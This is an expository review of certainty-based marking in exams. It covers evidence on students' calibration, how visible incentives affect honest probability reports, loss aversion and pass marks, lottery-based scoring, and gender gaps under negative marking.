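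In the Air Force's 1968 trial, 98 officer candidates retook a leadership exam from their course. Shuford and Massengill had planned to reuse a test from the day before, but the candidates had since gone over its results and were almost completely sure of every answer. So the researchers switched to an exam from some weeks earlier, which the candidates had partly forgotten. Thirteen candidates were right every time they claimed complete confidence. Most of the detailed analysis, which came from the company promoting the method, covered ten people chosen from the two extremes, where luck exaggerates differences.

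School pupils can also rate their answers sensibly. *Confidence and Competence with Mathematical Procedures* (Foster, 2016) reports on 336 pupils aged 11 to 14 in England. In a single lesson, they answered ten questions on negative numbers and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong. They marked their own papers and got no grade. Pupils with more right answers tended to give higher ratings (correlation 0.55).

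A correlation is not enough to show good calibration, since it would stay the same if every pupil's ratings were two points too high. The averages are more helpful. Among the 195 pupils whose sex the teachers had recorded, the mean rating was 6.7 and the mean number right was 6.6 out of 10, although boys and girls differed. Pupils were still overconfident on some questions. Only 42% correctly worked out 6 − (−1), but the average confidence across all pupils was above 5.

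These marks follow the same improper rule that Ben-Simon and colleagues used in 1997, although Foster describes them as an incentive for truthful ratings. A pupil who is 70% sure expects 2.8 marks for honestly writing 7 and 4 marks for writing 10. Most pupils apparently didn't notice that exaggerating could raise their expected score. Their teachers had told them to write 5 if they were 50% sure, and many seem to have done this even when it lowered their score. One pupil got all ten questions right but scored only 66 out of 100.

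This is some of the best classroom evidence of sincerity, because the pupils gave moderate ratings even though the marks favoured extreme ones. That sincerity may not last, since many pupils said after seeing their scores that they would give higher ratings next time. This could be a sensible correction for underconfidence under a proper scheme, but under these marks it is also a step towards writing 10 for everything, so practice could make the ratings less honest.

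A longer trial could have tested this. Foster (2021), in *Implementing Confidence Assessment in Low-Stakes, Formative Mathematics Assessments*, used the same marks with pupils in four schools for between three weeks and a school year. Among the 475 pupils in the trial, those who rated their confidence made about the same progress in mathematics as those who didn't. Foster expected calibration to improve with repeated use, but the trial compared only pupils' scores in ordinary tests.

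### Does explaining the marks make reports less honest?

Gardner-Medwin wanted a marking scheme simple enough for students to remember and clear enough for them to see that honesty benefits them. Economists have a similar problem when they pay people to state how likely they think something is. Their experiments suggest that showing people the exact rewards can make their reports less honest.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the participants knew the odds, such as an eight in ten chance of red. They reported how likely red was. Because the experimenters had supplied the true probability, they knew what an honest report would be.

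Participants could win $8. Someone who reported a probability q for red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. This is the Brier score turned into a chance of winning a prize. With only one prize on offer, even someone who dislikes risk should want the highest chance of getting it. When red has an 80% chance, someone who reports honestly wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Someone who reports 70% instead wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall.

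The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, and how much else they learned about the rewards depended on the version.

| What participants saw | Reports that differed from the known probability | The same, when the known probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
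| Exact chances and a calculator for combining them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of how the prize draw worked, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Results after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Results after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Participants who saw the exact chances were almost twice as likely to misreport as those who saw no figures. Only 15% of them reported the known probability correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without figures. When the odds were uneven, most false reports erred towards 50%. A report of 50% gives a participant a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer chose. Some participants said afterwards that they had stayed at 50% for this reason, although it meant giving up a slightly better overall chance.

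The calculator helped, so part of the problem was that people found it hard to combine the two chances. Danz and colleagues estimated that, at uneven odds, this difficulty accounted for about 25% of the false reports by people who saw the chances. They attributed 38% to the task itself, including confusion, and the other 37% to other features of the rewards. They found a similar effect online with the ordinary Brier rule, where 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the figures and 25.6% when they didn't.

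The effect also appeared when participants had to work out a probability themselves after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the figures were displayed, 33% of these reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most of the other versions. This gap is smaller, but it matters more for exams because students are never given the probability that they are right.

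Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa re-analysed the original data in their *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but they didn't test new people. A separate online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon is more informative. As 190researchblog reports in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people paid under the same prize rule made larger errors than people who stated their beliefs with no reward for accuracy. The rule performed badly even with participants who were good with numbers.

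People can give useful certainty ratings even when the ratings don't affect their marks. In *Certainty rating in pre-and post-tests of study modules*, Luetsch and Burrows (2016) asked 29 pharmacists to rate their certainty in tests before and after each part of an online course. In 80% of the cases where pharmacists changed a right answer to a wrong one in the second test, they had said in the first that they were uncertain or had no idea. Their ratings seem to reflect how firmly they held an answer, although they had nothing to gain from rating honestly.

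### Would practised students react the same way?

These results are a serious objection to assuming that students will be honest because the marks reward honesty, but a weaker argument for hiding the marks. Danz and colleagues were uncomfortable with rewards that participants could not see. Secrecy also wouldn't last in a course with regular feedback. Participants who saw only their results after each round made few false reports at first, but within four rounds were misreporting as often as those who had seen the figures from the start.

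That finding also challenges the idea that practice is always enough, although the feedback differed from UCL's. Participants saw the chance of winning that each report had earned, which drew attention to how safe it was to report 50%. UCL students saw their marks and also how often they were right at each certainty level, over hundreds of questions, so they could tell whether they were claiming too little certainty.

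The UCL marks also give students a stronger reason to be honest. In the urn experiment, a person who is 90% sure and reports 70% lowers their chance of winning from 91% to 87%. A UCL student who is 90% sure and drops to level 2 lowers their average mark from 2.1 to 1.6. Danz and colleagues similarly suggested asking which broad range a belief falls in and making the rewards for a truthful answer starker. When they repeated an earlier experiment on competition, including the exact figures changed its conclusions. Without the figures, the conclusions matched those of the original study, which had simply paid people for correctly guessing their rank.

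If UCL students behaved like the participants in Pittsburgh, they would play safe by choosing level 1, where they can't lose marks, and their answers at that level would be right much more than 67% of the time. The 1995 students were right 56% of the time at level 1, and their clear errors were all towards overconfidence, so there is no sign of the Pittsburgh effect when nothing is at stake. The effect is more plausible in exams, where students are more cautious and have more reason to protect themselves because marks count.

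Rashidi and colleagues suspect that penalties as large as UCL's discourage students from choosing the highest certainty level. Their data can't show whether this is true, because they analysed 935 sets of answers from exams that didn't count towards progression and didn't report how often answers were right at each level. In their survey, 67% of respondents wanted no penalty for a wrong answer even at high certainty, but students can dislike a penalty and still report their certainty honestly.

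For now, teachers should keep the marks visible and simple, and tell students plainly that honest reports earn the most on average. They could also borrow the economists' method and add a few questions with known odds to a practice test. For example, a computer draws one ball from a bag of nine red balls and one blue, and the student has to name its colour. Anyone who understands the odds will say red and should choose level 3. A student who chooses level 1 is playing safe, not revealing a gap in their knowledge of physiology.

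## Measuring and correcting the effect of attitudes to risk

A student who cautiously reports less certainty than they have may still understand the marking scheme. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report earns the highest mark on average, but a student can reasonably want something else, such as avoiding a large loss or getting just enough marks to pass.

Under the UCL scheme, a student who is 85% sure of an answer would average 1.65 marks by choosing level 3 and 1.40 by choosing level 2. But a wrong answer loses 6 marks at level 3 and only 2 at level 2, so a student who dislikes the risk of a larger loss may choose level 2 despite its lower average.

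Economists distinguish two attitudes that lead to this choice. Risk aversion means preferring a safer result to a gamble with the same average, often because each extra mark is worth less to the student than the one before. Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Continuous scales have the same problem. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) points out that a risk-averse person paid by the Brier rule may prefer to report a figure between 50% and what they believe.

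### How loss aversion moves the thresholds

The threshold for moving up a level is l/(g + l), where g is the extra gain and l the extra loss. If a student multiplies every loss by a weight λ before comparing it with a gain, the threshold rises to λl/(g + λl).

For a student who weighs losses double, λ is 2. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 to the gain and 2 to the loss, which feels like 4, so the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 to the gain and 4 to the loss, which feels like 8, so the threshold is 8/9, or 89%.

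| Weight on losses | Level 2 becomes attractive | Level 3 becomes attractive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 92% |

At 85% confidence, the student who counts losses double picks level 2 and gives up 0.25 marks on average. This shortfall is largest just below 89%, where it reaches 0.44 marks.

The number of marks lost over a whole paper depends on how often the student's certainty falls in these ranges. Suppose a paper has 250 true/false questions and the student's certainty is spread evenly from 50% to 100%. Choosing the best level every time would earn about 321 marks on average. A student who knows just as much but gives losses double weight when choosing would average about 298, or 7% less. That difference would rarely matter to a student in the middle of the class, but it could cause one near the pass mark to fail.

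### When passing matters more than the average

A pass mark can push students the other way. A student who reaches the last question needing three more marks to pass should choose level 3 however unsure they are, because only a right answer at that level earns three marks. A guess at level 3 loses 1.5 marks on average, but the loss doesn't matter to a student who would otherwise fail anyway.

A student who has exactly reached the pass mark with one answer left, and cares only about passing, should choose level 1 even if 95% sure of the answer. Level 1 can't lose marks, so it guarantees a pass, while level 3 carries a 5% risk of failing. Someone who cares only about passing may therefore claim too much or too little certainty, depending on their score so far.

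Few candidates know their score that precisely. UCL students marked their answers on paper forms that a machine read afterwards, so they saw no running total. A weak student can still decide at the start to gamble throughout, and on a short test this may work. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions, and the pass mark is 12. Honestly choosing level 1 throughout earns at most 10 marks, so the student is certain to fail. Claiming level 2 throughout lowers the average total from 6 marks to 4, but it gives the student about a 17% chance of passing, which takes at least eight right answers.

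A longer exam removes most of this temptation. On a 250-question paper with a pass mark of 300, the same student would need 200 right answers at level 2 but could expect only 150, and would almost never get the other 50 by luck.

Uncertainty about the pass mark also helps. *Student Performance and Loss Aversion* (Karle, Engelmann and Peitz, 2020) studied an economics exam in Germany where 50 points out of 90 guaranteed a pass, but the examiners could lower the pass mark after seeing the results. Students couldn't tell whether one more point would change their grade, so the researchers did not expect them to guess more when they feared failing. Examiners who want students to report their confidence honestly have some reason to leave the pass mark uncertain too, although students may think it unfair not to know the standard in advance.

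### How cautious students are in exams

The UCL records suggest that caution is the more common problem. Gardner-Medwin compared exams with voluntary coursework and found that students were more cautious in exams. At every certainty level, the percentage of right answers differed between the two by much more than chance could explain.

The comparison is useful because the same students used the same mark scheme in both settings. A student who simply misjudges how much they know should do so in coursework too, so a change between coursework and the exam suggests that the stakes had an effect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because students usually know more by the end of the year. Revision can turn many answers that were 85% certain into near-certainties. The percentage right at level 3 would then rise even if the student's threshold for choosing that level had stayed the same.

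In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) measured the size of the problem in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. At each certainty level, most students' percentages of right answers fell in the range where that level was the best choice. When a student's percentage fell outside that range, he re-marked all their answers at that level as if they had chosen the level that matched their percentage. These adjustments raised scores by an average of 1.2%.

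The adjustment for underconfidence exceeded 2% on 18% of the papers, while the adjustment for overconfidence exceeded 2% on only 3.1%. Overclaiming was far rarer than excessive caution, whereas it was more common among the clear errors in the 1995 practice data. We would expect more caution if students were protecting themselves from large losses. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the caution came from attitudes to risk and how much from students honestly underrating their own knowledge.

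To separate the two, researchers need a measure of attitudes to risk that doesn't come from the exam. Three months before the German exam, Karle and colleagues offered students a series of coin tosses in which they could win €4 or lose an amount between €0.60 and €4. A student who accepted a possible loss of €2 but no more was treating a €2 loss as equal to a €4 gain, and so had a loss weight of 2. The researchers matched these choices with the exam results of 646 students.

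The exam gave three points for a right answer, one for a blank and none for a wrong answer, so answering instead of leaving a blank gains two points or loses one. If a student weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, answering is worthwhile when their chance of being right is above λ/(λ + 2). This threshold is 33% for a student without loss aversion and 50% for one who weighs losses double. As this predicts, the more loss-averse students left more questions blank. They also scored lower.

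Loss-averse students might have known less. Karle and colleagues took account of scores on a short reasoning test, which they considered an imperfect measure of ability. They also checked how often students were right on the questions they chose to answer. Loss-averse students should be right more often if loss aversion makes them more selective about which questions to answer, but less often if they are just weaker. Among students from outside economics and business, many of whom left several blanks, the more loss-averse were right more often on the questions they answered. Economics and business students answered nearly everything, and their results better fitted the explanation that loss-averse students were weaker.

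Loss aversion probably lowers some students' marks, though the evidence comes from questions left blank, not from choices of certainty level. Ordinary risk aversion mattered less. Measured with coin tosses that carried no risk of losing money, it did not help predict who would answer a question. For designers of CBM schemes, this suggests that negative marks matter more than how widely the marks vary.

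### Does the score measure temperament?

If attitudes to risk affect scores, a confidence test partly measures personality. Researchers have worried about this for almost as long as the tests have existed. Around 1940, the American researcher Frances Swineford treated the habit of claiming high confidence for wrong answers as a personality trait, and Ahlgren's 1969 paper on confidence-weighted scores had "personality bias" in its title.

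Robson tested the idea with ordinary negative marking. A class of 48 students took a 100-question exam in two halves. In one half they had to answer every question, and in the other they were told not to guess because each wrong answer would cancel a right one. The difference between a student's two scores was related to their result on a 35-item test of willingness to take risks, and a relation that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Robson concluded that announcing a penalty allowed personality to affect the scores.

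The finding is a fair warning about penalties, but it applies only partly to CBM. Robson's students had to either risk a full mark or not answer, so a timid student got no credit for partial knowledge. Under the UCL scheme, the same student can answer at level 1 without risking a mark.

Gardner-Medwin has a different reply to critics who fear that CBM favours bold personalities. If students' certainty doesn't match their results, he argues, they should learn this from feedback and correct it, especially if they are going to be doctors. That is a good answer for students who misjudge themselves, but less convincing for students who know they are 85% sure and still don't want to risk six marks. Feedback can show them how many marks they lose by being cautious, but their judgement of their own knowledge needs no correction, and they may carry on as before. Karle and colleagues are stricter: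 if a test is supposed to measure knowledge, loss aversion should not affect the score at all. Penalties, they argue, make scores more precise by discouraging lucky guesses but also put loss-averse students at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is more serious if a group of students, such as women, is more loss-averse on average.

### Many small questions

The simplest remedy is to use many questions, each worth a small share of the total. As Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) explain in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, good and bad luck tend to cancel over many reports, so people who care only about their final total should behave almost as if they had no aversion to risk.

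Suppose a student answers 250 questions and is 85% sure of each answer. On any one question, choosing level 3 has a 15% chance of scoring four marks less than level 2. Over the whole paper, level 3 scores higher if more than 200 answers are right, which has a probability of about 98%, and its average advantage is over 60 marks. The total is also almost certain to be well above zero, so a student who thinks only about the total has no reason to fear a loss.

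The weakness of this argument is that people may not think about the total. Sonnemans and Offerman cite experiments in which repetition did not have the expected effect. The German exam results also suggest that students do not think about the total. If loss-averse students had been aiming at a target for the whole exam, those who expected to miss it should have answered more questions than their classmates, not fewer. Karle and colleagues therefore assumed that students treat each question as a separate gamble. A teacher could encourage students to think about the total by showing them, after a practice test, what they would have earned overall at a higher or lower level.

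### Re-marking at the best level

Gardner-Medwin's adjustment, applied after the exam, compensates students who chose confidence levels that were too low. Suppose a student chooses level 2 for 80 answers and gets 68 right, or 85%. At level 2 these answers earn 136 − 24 = 112 marks. At level 3 they would have earned 204 − 72 = 132, so the student receives 20 more marks. He called the method "perhaps generous", but it meant that no student who failed could blame poor calibration alone.

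Re-marking corrects only part of the effect of caution. For the student who weighs losses double and whose certainty is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the level 2 answers cover certainties of 80% to 89%. They are right about 84% of the time, so re-marking moves them to level 3. The level 1 answers cover certainties from 50% to 80% and are right about 65% of the time. Because this is just under the threshold of 67%, they appear to be correctly placed, and re-marking leaves them at level 1. The student gets back about 10 of the 23 marks lost through caution. No adjustment to level 1 as a whole can recover the rest, because the answer sheet doesn't show which of those answers were 75% certain and which were guesses.

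Re-marking also changes the incentives if students know about it in advance. A student who claims level 3 for answers that turn out to be 75% right will be marked as if they had chosen level 2, so they lose no marks by overclaiming. Students still gain by separating their more certain answers from their less certain ones, but they no longer need to give each group the right level. The adjustment also only ever raises scores, so it compensates for some bad luck. For example, a student who is exactly 80% sure of 40 answers and happens to get only 30 right will gain ten marks from it. Re-marking is therefore better as protection against an unjust fail than as the normal way of marking.

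### Estimating each student's attitude

Another approach is to measure how each person responds to risk and then work backwards from their reports to their beliefs. Sonnemans and Offerman tried this with 21 people in Amsterdam. In the first part, participants saw 20 tosses of a coin and reported how likely it was to be a false coin, one that tended to repeat its last result. The Brier rule set their payment.

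In the second part, participants knew the odds and made nine choices, each from a list of 21 gambles with the same payments as in the first part. When the chance of the first outcome was 80%, the gamble equivalent to an honest report paid 9,600 points for that outcome and 3,600 for the other, an average of 8,400. The gamble equivalent to reporting 70% paid 9,100 and 5,100, an average of 8,300. If someone chose the second gamble, the researchers concluded that this person would report 70% when they believed 80%. They could then read a report of 70% in the first part as a belief of 80%. The correction works whether the person dislikes risk or has a distorted view of probabilities, because it relies only on the pattern of choices.

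The corrections were small. In 79% of cases the corrected figure was within five percentage points of the report, and the average fell only from 60.8% to 60.3%, so attitudes to risk hardly distorted these reports on average. But 8,000 points were worth one guilder, about 45 US cents, so participants had little to lose. The experiment doesn't show how they would behave if a degree were at stake.

In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues later extended the correction to more theories of how people make decisions under risk, and showed in an experiment that it was workable.

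The method would be hard to use in a school. Three of the 21 participants in Amsterdam made choices so inconsistent that the researchers had to leave them out, and an examiner can't leave candidates out. Some people also give the same report for a range of beliefs. One participant's choices were the same for anything from 90% to 100%, so the best the researchers could do was read a report of 100% as 95%. And if students knew that their choices between gambles would affect their marks, they would have a reason to misrepresent those choices as well.

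An examiner could avoid measuring each student's attitude to losses by making the penalties milder for everyone. With penalties of 0, −1 and −3, a student who weighs losses double would feel them as 0, −2 and −6 and would again have the thresholds of 67% and 80%. But the thresholds for a student without loss aversion would fall to 50% and 67%, so a single set of marks can produce the intended thresholds for only one attitude to losses.

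### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui's remedy makes attitudes to risk irrelevant, at least in theory. Under this rule, which the Pittsburgh urn experiments also used, a better score gives a higher chance of winning a single fixed prize.

After someone makes a report, the experimenter calculates its squared error and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The person wins if the error is smaller than the random number.

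If winning is worth w to a person and not winning is worth v, then a chance q of winning is worth v + q(w − v) on average. As long as w is greater than v, this rises in a straight line with q, so the person should always want the highest possible q. How much they dislike risk makes no difference, because there are only two possible results and no safer one in between.

The UCL marks can work the same way. They run from −6 to 3, so adding 6 to a mark and dividing the result by 9 turns it into a probability between 0 and 1.

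| Level | Chance of the prize if right | Chance of the prize if wrong | Overall chance for a student who is 85% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 67% | 76% |
| 2 | 89% | 44% | 82% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 85% |

Anyone who is more than 80% sure now has the best chance of winning the prize by choosing level 3, including the student who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. A pass is also a single prize, but a pass mark distorts students' reports of certainty because the chance of passing doesn't rise in a straight line with marks. This lottery should avoid that distortion because the chance of winning does rise in a straight line with marks.

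The experimental evidence is mixed. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that paying in lottery tickets did not make people neutral towards risk, and that it worked much worse than paying in money. In Hossain and Okui's own experiments, people's reports of a known probability were closer to the truth with the lottery than with the ordinary Brier rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh got the same result in *Replication* (2020) when different people used each rule, so it did not depend on people comparing the two.

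The lottery does better than the Brier rule, but people in Pittsburgh still often misreported under it. Danz and colleagues also measured participants' attitudes to risk, which did not predict who would misreport or lean towards 50%. In another version, they removed the question about beliefs and asked people to choose between pairs of chances, given the odds. Most people still failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, and their errors again leaned towards the middle.

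These results show that reports can be pulled towards 50% even when risk aversion should have no effect, although economists had long taken such a pull as a sign of risk aversion. A cautious report may appeal partly because it seems to protect against being wrong for little loss. Someone who is 99% sure but reports 89% raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if they are wrong, and lowers it by only about one percentage point if they are right. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed many such tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

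Hossain and Okui also acknowledge that the method fails when people have a separate stake in the outcome. For example, if a school gives ordinary marks for right answers and runs a prize draw for good certainty reports, a student could understate their certainty to improve their chance of the prize if the answer is wrong, as compensation for the lost mark.

A more obvious drawback of the lottery in a graded exam is that two students with identical answers and certainty could receive different results because of a random draw, and few schools could defend that to the student who lost. A teacher could still use the lottery in a practice test to find out whether a cautious student is worried about losing marks. If the student claims more certainty when only a prize is at stake, the penalties are a likely cause of the caution. If their certainty doesn't change, the student may be underrating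 their knowledge, which feedback can correct.

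## Testing for a gender gap

If women are more cautious than men on average, CBM gives them lower marks than men who know just as much. If a man and a woman are each 90% sure of 100 answers, and she chooses level 2 while he chooses level 3, she can expect 50 fewer marks, although an ordinary exam would probably give them similar marks. Critics of CBM often raise this possibility, usually because they think women are more often diffident or risk-averse. According to Gardner-Medwin, students usually reject the idea vigorously.

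### What to compare

To test whether women are more cautious than men, it is more revealing to compare the percentage of right answers at each level than how often each group chooses level 3. A student who knows less should choose level 3 less often, so a difference in how often people use it doesn't show that anyone is being too cautious. A cautious student saves level 3 for near-certainties and puts many good answers at levels that are too low, which raises the percentage right at every level.

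The table below shows three imaginary groups. Group A's certainty is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and its members choose the level with the highest average mark. Group B knows as much as group A but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Group C chooses levels as group A does but knows less, so its certainty runs only from 50% to 90%.

| Group | Right overall | Use of level 3 | Right at level 1 | Right at level 2 | Right at level 3 |
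|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | 58% | 73% | 90% |
| B, more cautious | 75% | 22% | 65% | 84% | 94% |
| C, knows less | 70% | 25% | 58% | 73% | 85% |

Groups B and C use level 3 about equally often, but only B loses marks through caution. B's percentages are higher than A's at all three levels.

This comparison has a weakness at level 3. Groups A and C follow the same rule, but C is right less often at that level because none of its answers are more than 90% certain. So if the women in a class know less than the men, they could be somewhat more cautious and still have the same percentage correct at level 3. The same is true of the men if they know less.

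The percentages also can't show whether a cautious woman underrates her knowledge or just dislikes the risk of losing marks.

### Men and women at UCL

The 1995 practice data from UCL show why the choice of test matters.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Practice sessions | 77 | 30 |
| Questions answered at level 3 | 58% | 31% |
| Right at level 1 | 56% | 57% |
| Right at level 2 | 71% | 72% |
| Right at level 3 | 82% | 85% |
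| Right overall | 71% | 64% |

Men used level 3, the top level, almost twice as often as women, but the percentages right at each level were nearly the same for both. Gardner-Medwin concluded that men used level 3 more mainly because they knew more. Their overall accuracy was seven points higher, and their use of level 3 was 27 points higher. Among the imaginary groups, C is only five points less accurate than A, but its use of level 3 is 15 points lower, so the gap in accuracy could explain most of the gap in the use of level 3.

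The women knew less, so if both sexes chose levels in the same way, the women should have been right slightly less often than the men at level 3. Instead, they were right slightly more often. This suggests that the women were a little more cautious or the men a little overconfident, and other results favour the second explanation. Of the 15 sessions with clear shortfalls at level 2 or 3, 14 were by men, including the four worst. If sex made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 25. However, men also gave more answers at level 3, which made their shortfalls easier to detect.

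All three of the women's percentages fell in the proper range, so any caution they had did not put whole groups of answers at the wrong level. But 30 sessions by anonymous volunteers are too few to support firm conclusions about women in general.

Gardner-Medwin's later comparison of practice and exams is stronger evidence, because it covered 190 women and 141 men and included exams that counted. He found no significant difference between the sexes in the percentage of correct answers at any certainty level, in practice or in exams. The same comparison showed that students were more cautious in exams than in practice, so the method could detect differences in caution.

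The smallest gap between women and men that the study could have detected depends on how much individual students' percentages vary. Suppose their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 points at each level. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then 10 × √(1/190 + 1/141), or about 1.1 points. A true difference of 3 points would be statistically significant roughly three times in four.

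We can translate this into marks by assuming that men chose levels ideally and women gave extra weight to losses. If women weighed losses 1.2 times as heavily as gains, their accuracy at level 2 would be about 3 percentage points higher than men's. On a 250-question paper with certainty spread evenly from 50% to 100%, they would lose about 2 marks out of a possible 321. If they weighed losses 1.5 times as heavily, the difference in accuracy would be about 7 points and they would lose about 9 marks. The UCL comparison could easily have missed the smaller gap, but it would almost certainly have revealed the larger one.

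These students were well practised, so the result is only weak evidence about beginners. Gardner-Medwin accepted that the sexes might differ temporarily when they first use the scheme. He also checked for ethnic differences by a different method, comparing the CBM scores of students with similar percentages of correct answers, and found almost identical results across the groups at UCL. Examiners could use that method for men and women too, since it directly measures how many marks one group loses relative to another with the same number of correct answers.

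### Larger gaps under negative marking

Research on negative marking gives more reason to worry about a gender gap. *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) analysed 9,906 tests from a Madrid mathematics contest for pupils aged 10 to 17. Each test had 25 questions with five options each. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions but 1 point on the last 12, where answering could therefore gain a pupil 4 points or lose them 1, compared with leaving a blank. On those questions, answering raised a pupil's expected score if they had more than a 20% chance of being right.

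On average, girls left 5.40 of the last 12 questions blank, and boys left 4.51. But girls also left slightly more blanks in the first part, where leaving a blank could never help. The effect of the reward is therefore how much the gap in blanks grew, which was 0.14 standard deviations. The girls' disadvantage in scores grew by much less, about 0.04 standard deviations, or half a point out of 60. This moved girls down roughly ten places in rankings that averaged about 1,000 places.

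Stronger pupils accounted for most of the effect. Among them, the gap in blanks grew by 0.26 standard deviations, while weaker pupils showed no significant change. The reward always came in the second part, so fatigue could also have widened the gap if girls tired sooner. However, girls did not fall behind in the second half of the three previous contests, which had one rule throughout.

The gap was larger in the German exam that Karle and colleagues studied, which also gave a point for a blank. Women answered about 22 of the 29 questions and men about 25. After adjustment for age, field of study and reasoning test score, women answered two fewer questions than men and scored 4.2 points lower out of 87.

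The gap in scores seemed to shrink the next year, when the university stopped rewarding blanks. Karle and colleagues reported each year's gap as a multiple of its standard error, 7.2 with the reward and 4.7 without it. These figures don't show how many points women gained, and the two exams had different questions and students.

*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (Hartford and Spearman, 2014) studies a similar change at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. First-year economics students took tests with negative marking in 2012 (1,111 students) and without it in 2013 (1,339 students). Women scored 3.4 percentage points below men with negative marking and 1.2 points below without it, so negative marking appeared to widen the gap by 2.2 points.

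The estimated effect was larger among high scorers, at 4.3 points for students at the 75th percentile and 7.5 at the 90th. That would be serious where scholarships go to the top of the class. But when Hartford and Spearman adjusted for school mathematics and English results, the effect was no longer larger among high scorers, while the average effect of about two points remained. They argued that the school results were closely tied to sex and had absorbed part of its effect. They may be right, but the average is a safer figure than the estimates for the best students because it changed little after the adjustment.

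Coffman and Klinowski also compared scores on Chile's university entrance exam before and after a change in marking. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite this work among the studies in which marking wrong answers differently from blanks significantly worsened women's results relative to men's.

The exams most similar to UCL's were at Nottingham's medical school. Kelly and Dennick (2009), in *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations*, examined results from 359 courses over eight years. Women did significantly better in 85 of them and men in 26. Where an exam had true/false questions with negative marking and an option to abstain, the odds of a significant male advantage were 16.7 times as high. These odds measure how often men did significantly better, not the size of the gap in marks.

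Kelly and Dennick also looked at individual answers in the 15 true/false exams with the largest male advantage. Women abstained on 3% more questions and got 3% fewer right, while both sexes got about the same percentage wrong. If men had gained their extra right answers by blind guessing, they would have got about as many extra wrong answers. It seems more likely that the women held back answers they would mostly have got right, or that the men knew somewhat more.

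### Evidence that penalties don't hurt women

In the best-designed experiment on penalties in a real exam, however, penalties increased women's lead over men. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, gave more than 500 economics students in Spain a final exam and randomly varied which questions carried penalties, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. Women did better than men on questions both with and without penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently, but this did not lower their overall scores.

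These women were more able on average than the men in the class, which may have protected them. But ability alone doesn't explain this, because in Madrid the effect was strongest among the most able girls. Karle and colleagues suggest that students in some exams underestimate how hard the questions are. If so, answering less often can save more marks than it loses.

Guessing probably explains only a small part of most gender gaps in scores. Ben-Shakhar and Sinai, in *Gender Differences in Multiple-Choice Tests* (1991), found that men and women differed consistently in their readiness to guess. Correcting scores for guessing reduced men's advantage in every case, but only slightly.

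Together, these studies provide much stronger evidence of a gender gap in the number of questions left blank than of a large gender gap in marks. A gap in blanks can easily exist without a large gap in marks, because students lose very little by skipping questions they would barely have gained from answering.

### Dislike of risk or doubts about ability

Researchers disagree about why women leave more blanks. The cause matters to teachers, because feedback can correct mistaken doubts about ability but may not change a dislike of losses. Iriberri and Rey-Biel think the main reason is risk aversion. After the contest, they asked pupils how sure they had needed to be before answering, with choices from "absolutely sure" to "always". The extra gap between girls and boys was no longer significant once they adjusted for these replies, whereas adjusting for pupils' confidence in their mathematics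 hardly changed it.

The question about risk asks pupils to describe the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so a girl who left many blanks because she doubted her ability could truthfully say that she answered only when sure. Iriberri and Rey-Biel acknowledge that confidence also affects this measure. Hartford and Spearman also blame risk aversion, but they inferred it from the scores rather than measuring it.

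Measures taken outside the exam leave more of the gender gap unexplained. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment with history questions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women answered fewer questions than men, even though the sexes did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Attitudes to risk explained less than half the gap. Participants who skipped questions also scored lower than others who knew as much.

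In Karle and colleagues' coin tosses in Germany, the median man would risk losing at most €1.80 for an equal chance of winning €4, while the median woman would risk only €1.20. Loss aversion explained just a quarter of the gap between men and women in questions answered. Adding a measure of confidence raised this to about 40%. So dislike of losses matters, but both of these studies left more than half the gap unexplained.

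The gap also depends on the exam subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (Saygin and Atwater, 2021) found that on Turkey's university entrance exam, women left significantly more questions blank than men only among students taking the quantitative route. In that group, the gap was larger in mathematics and on difficult questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk should make women more cautious in every subject, so the reversal fits better with differences in how well students know each subject or think they know it.

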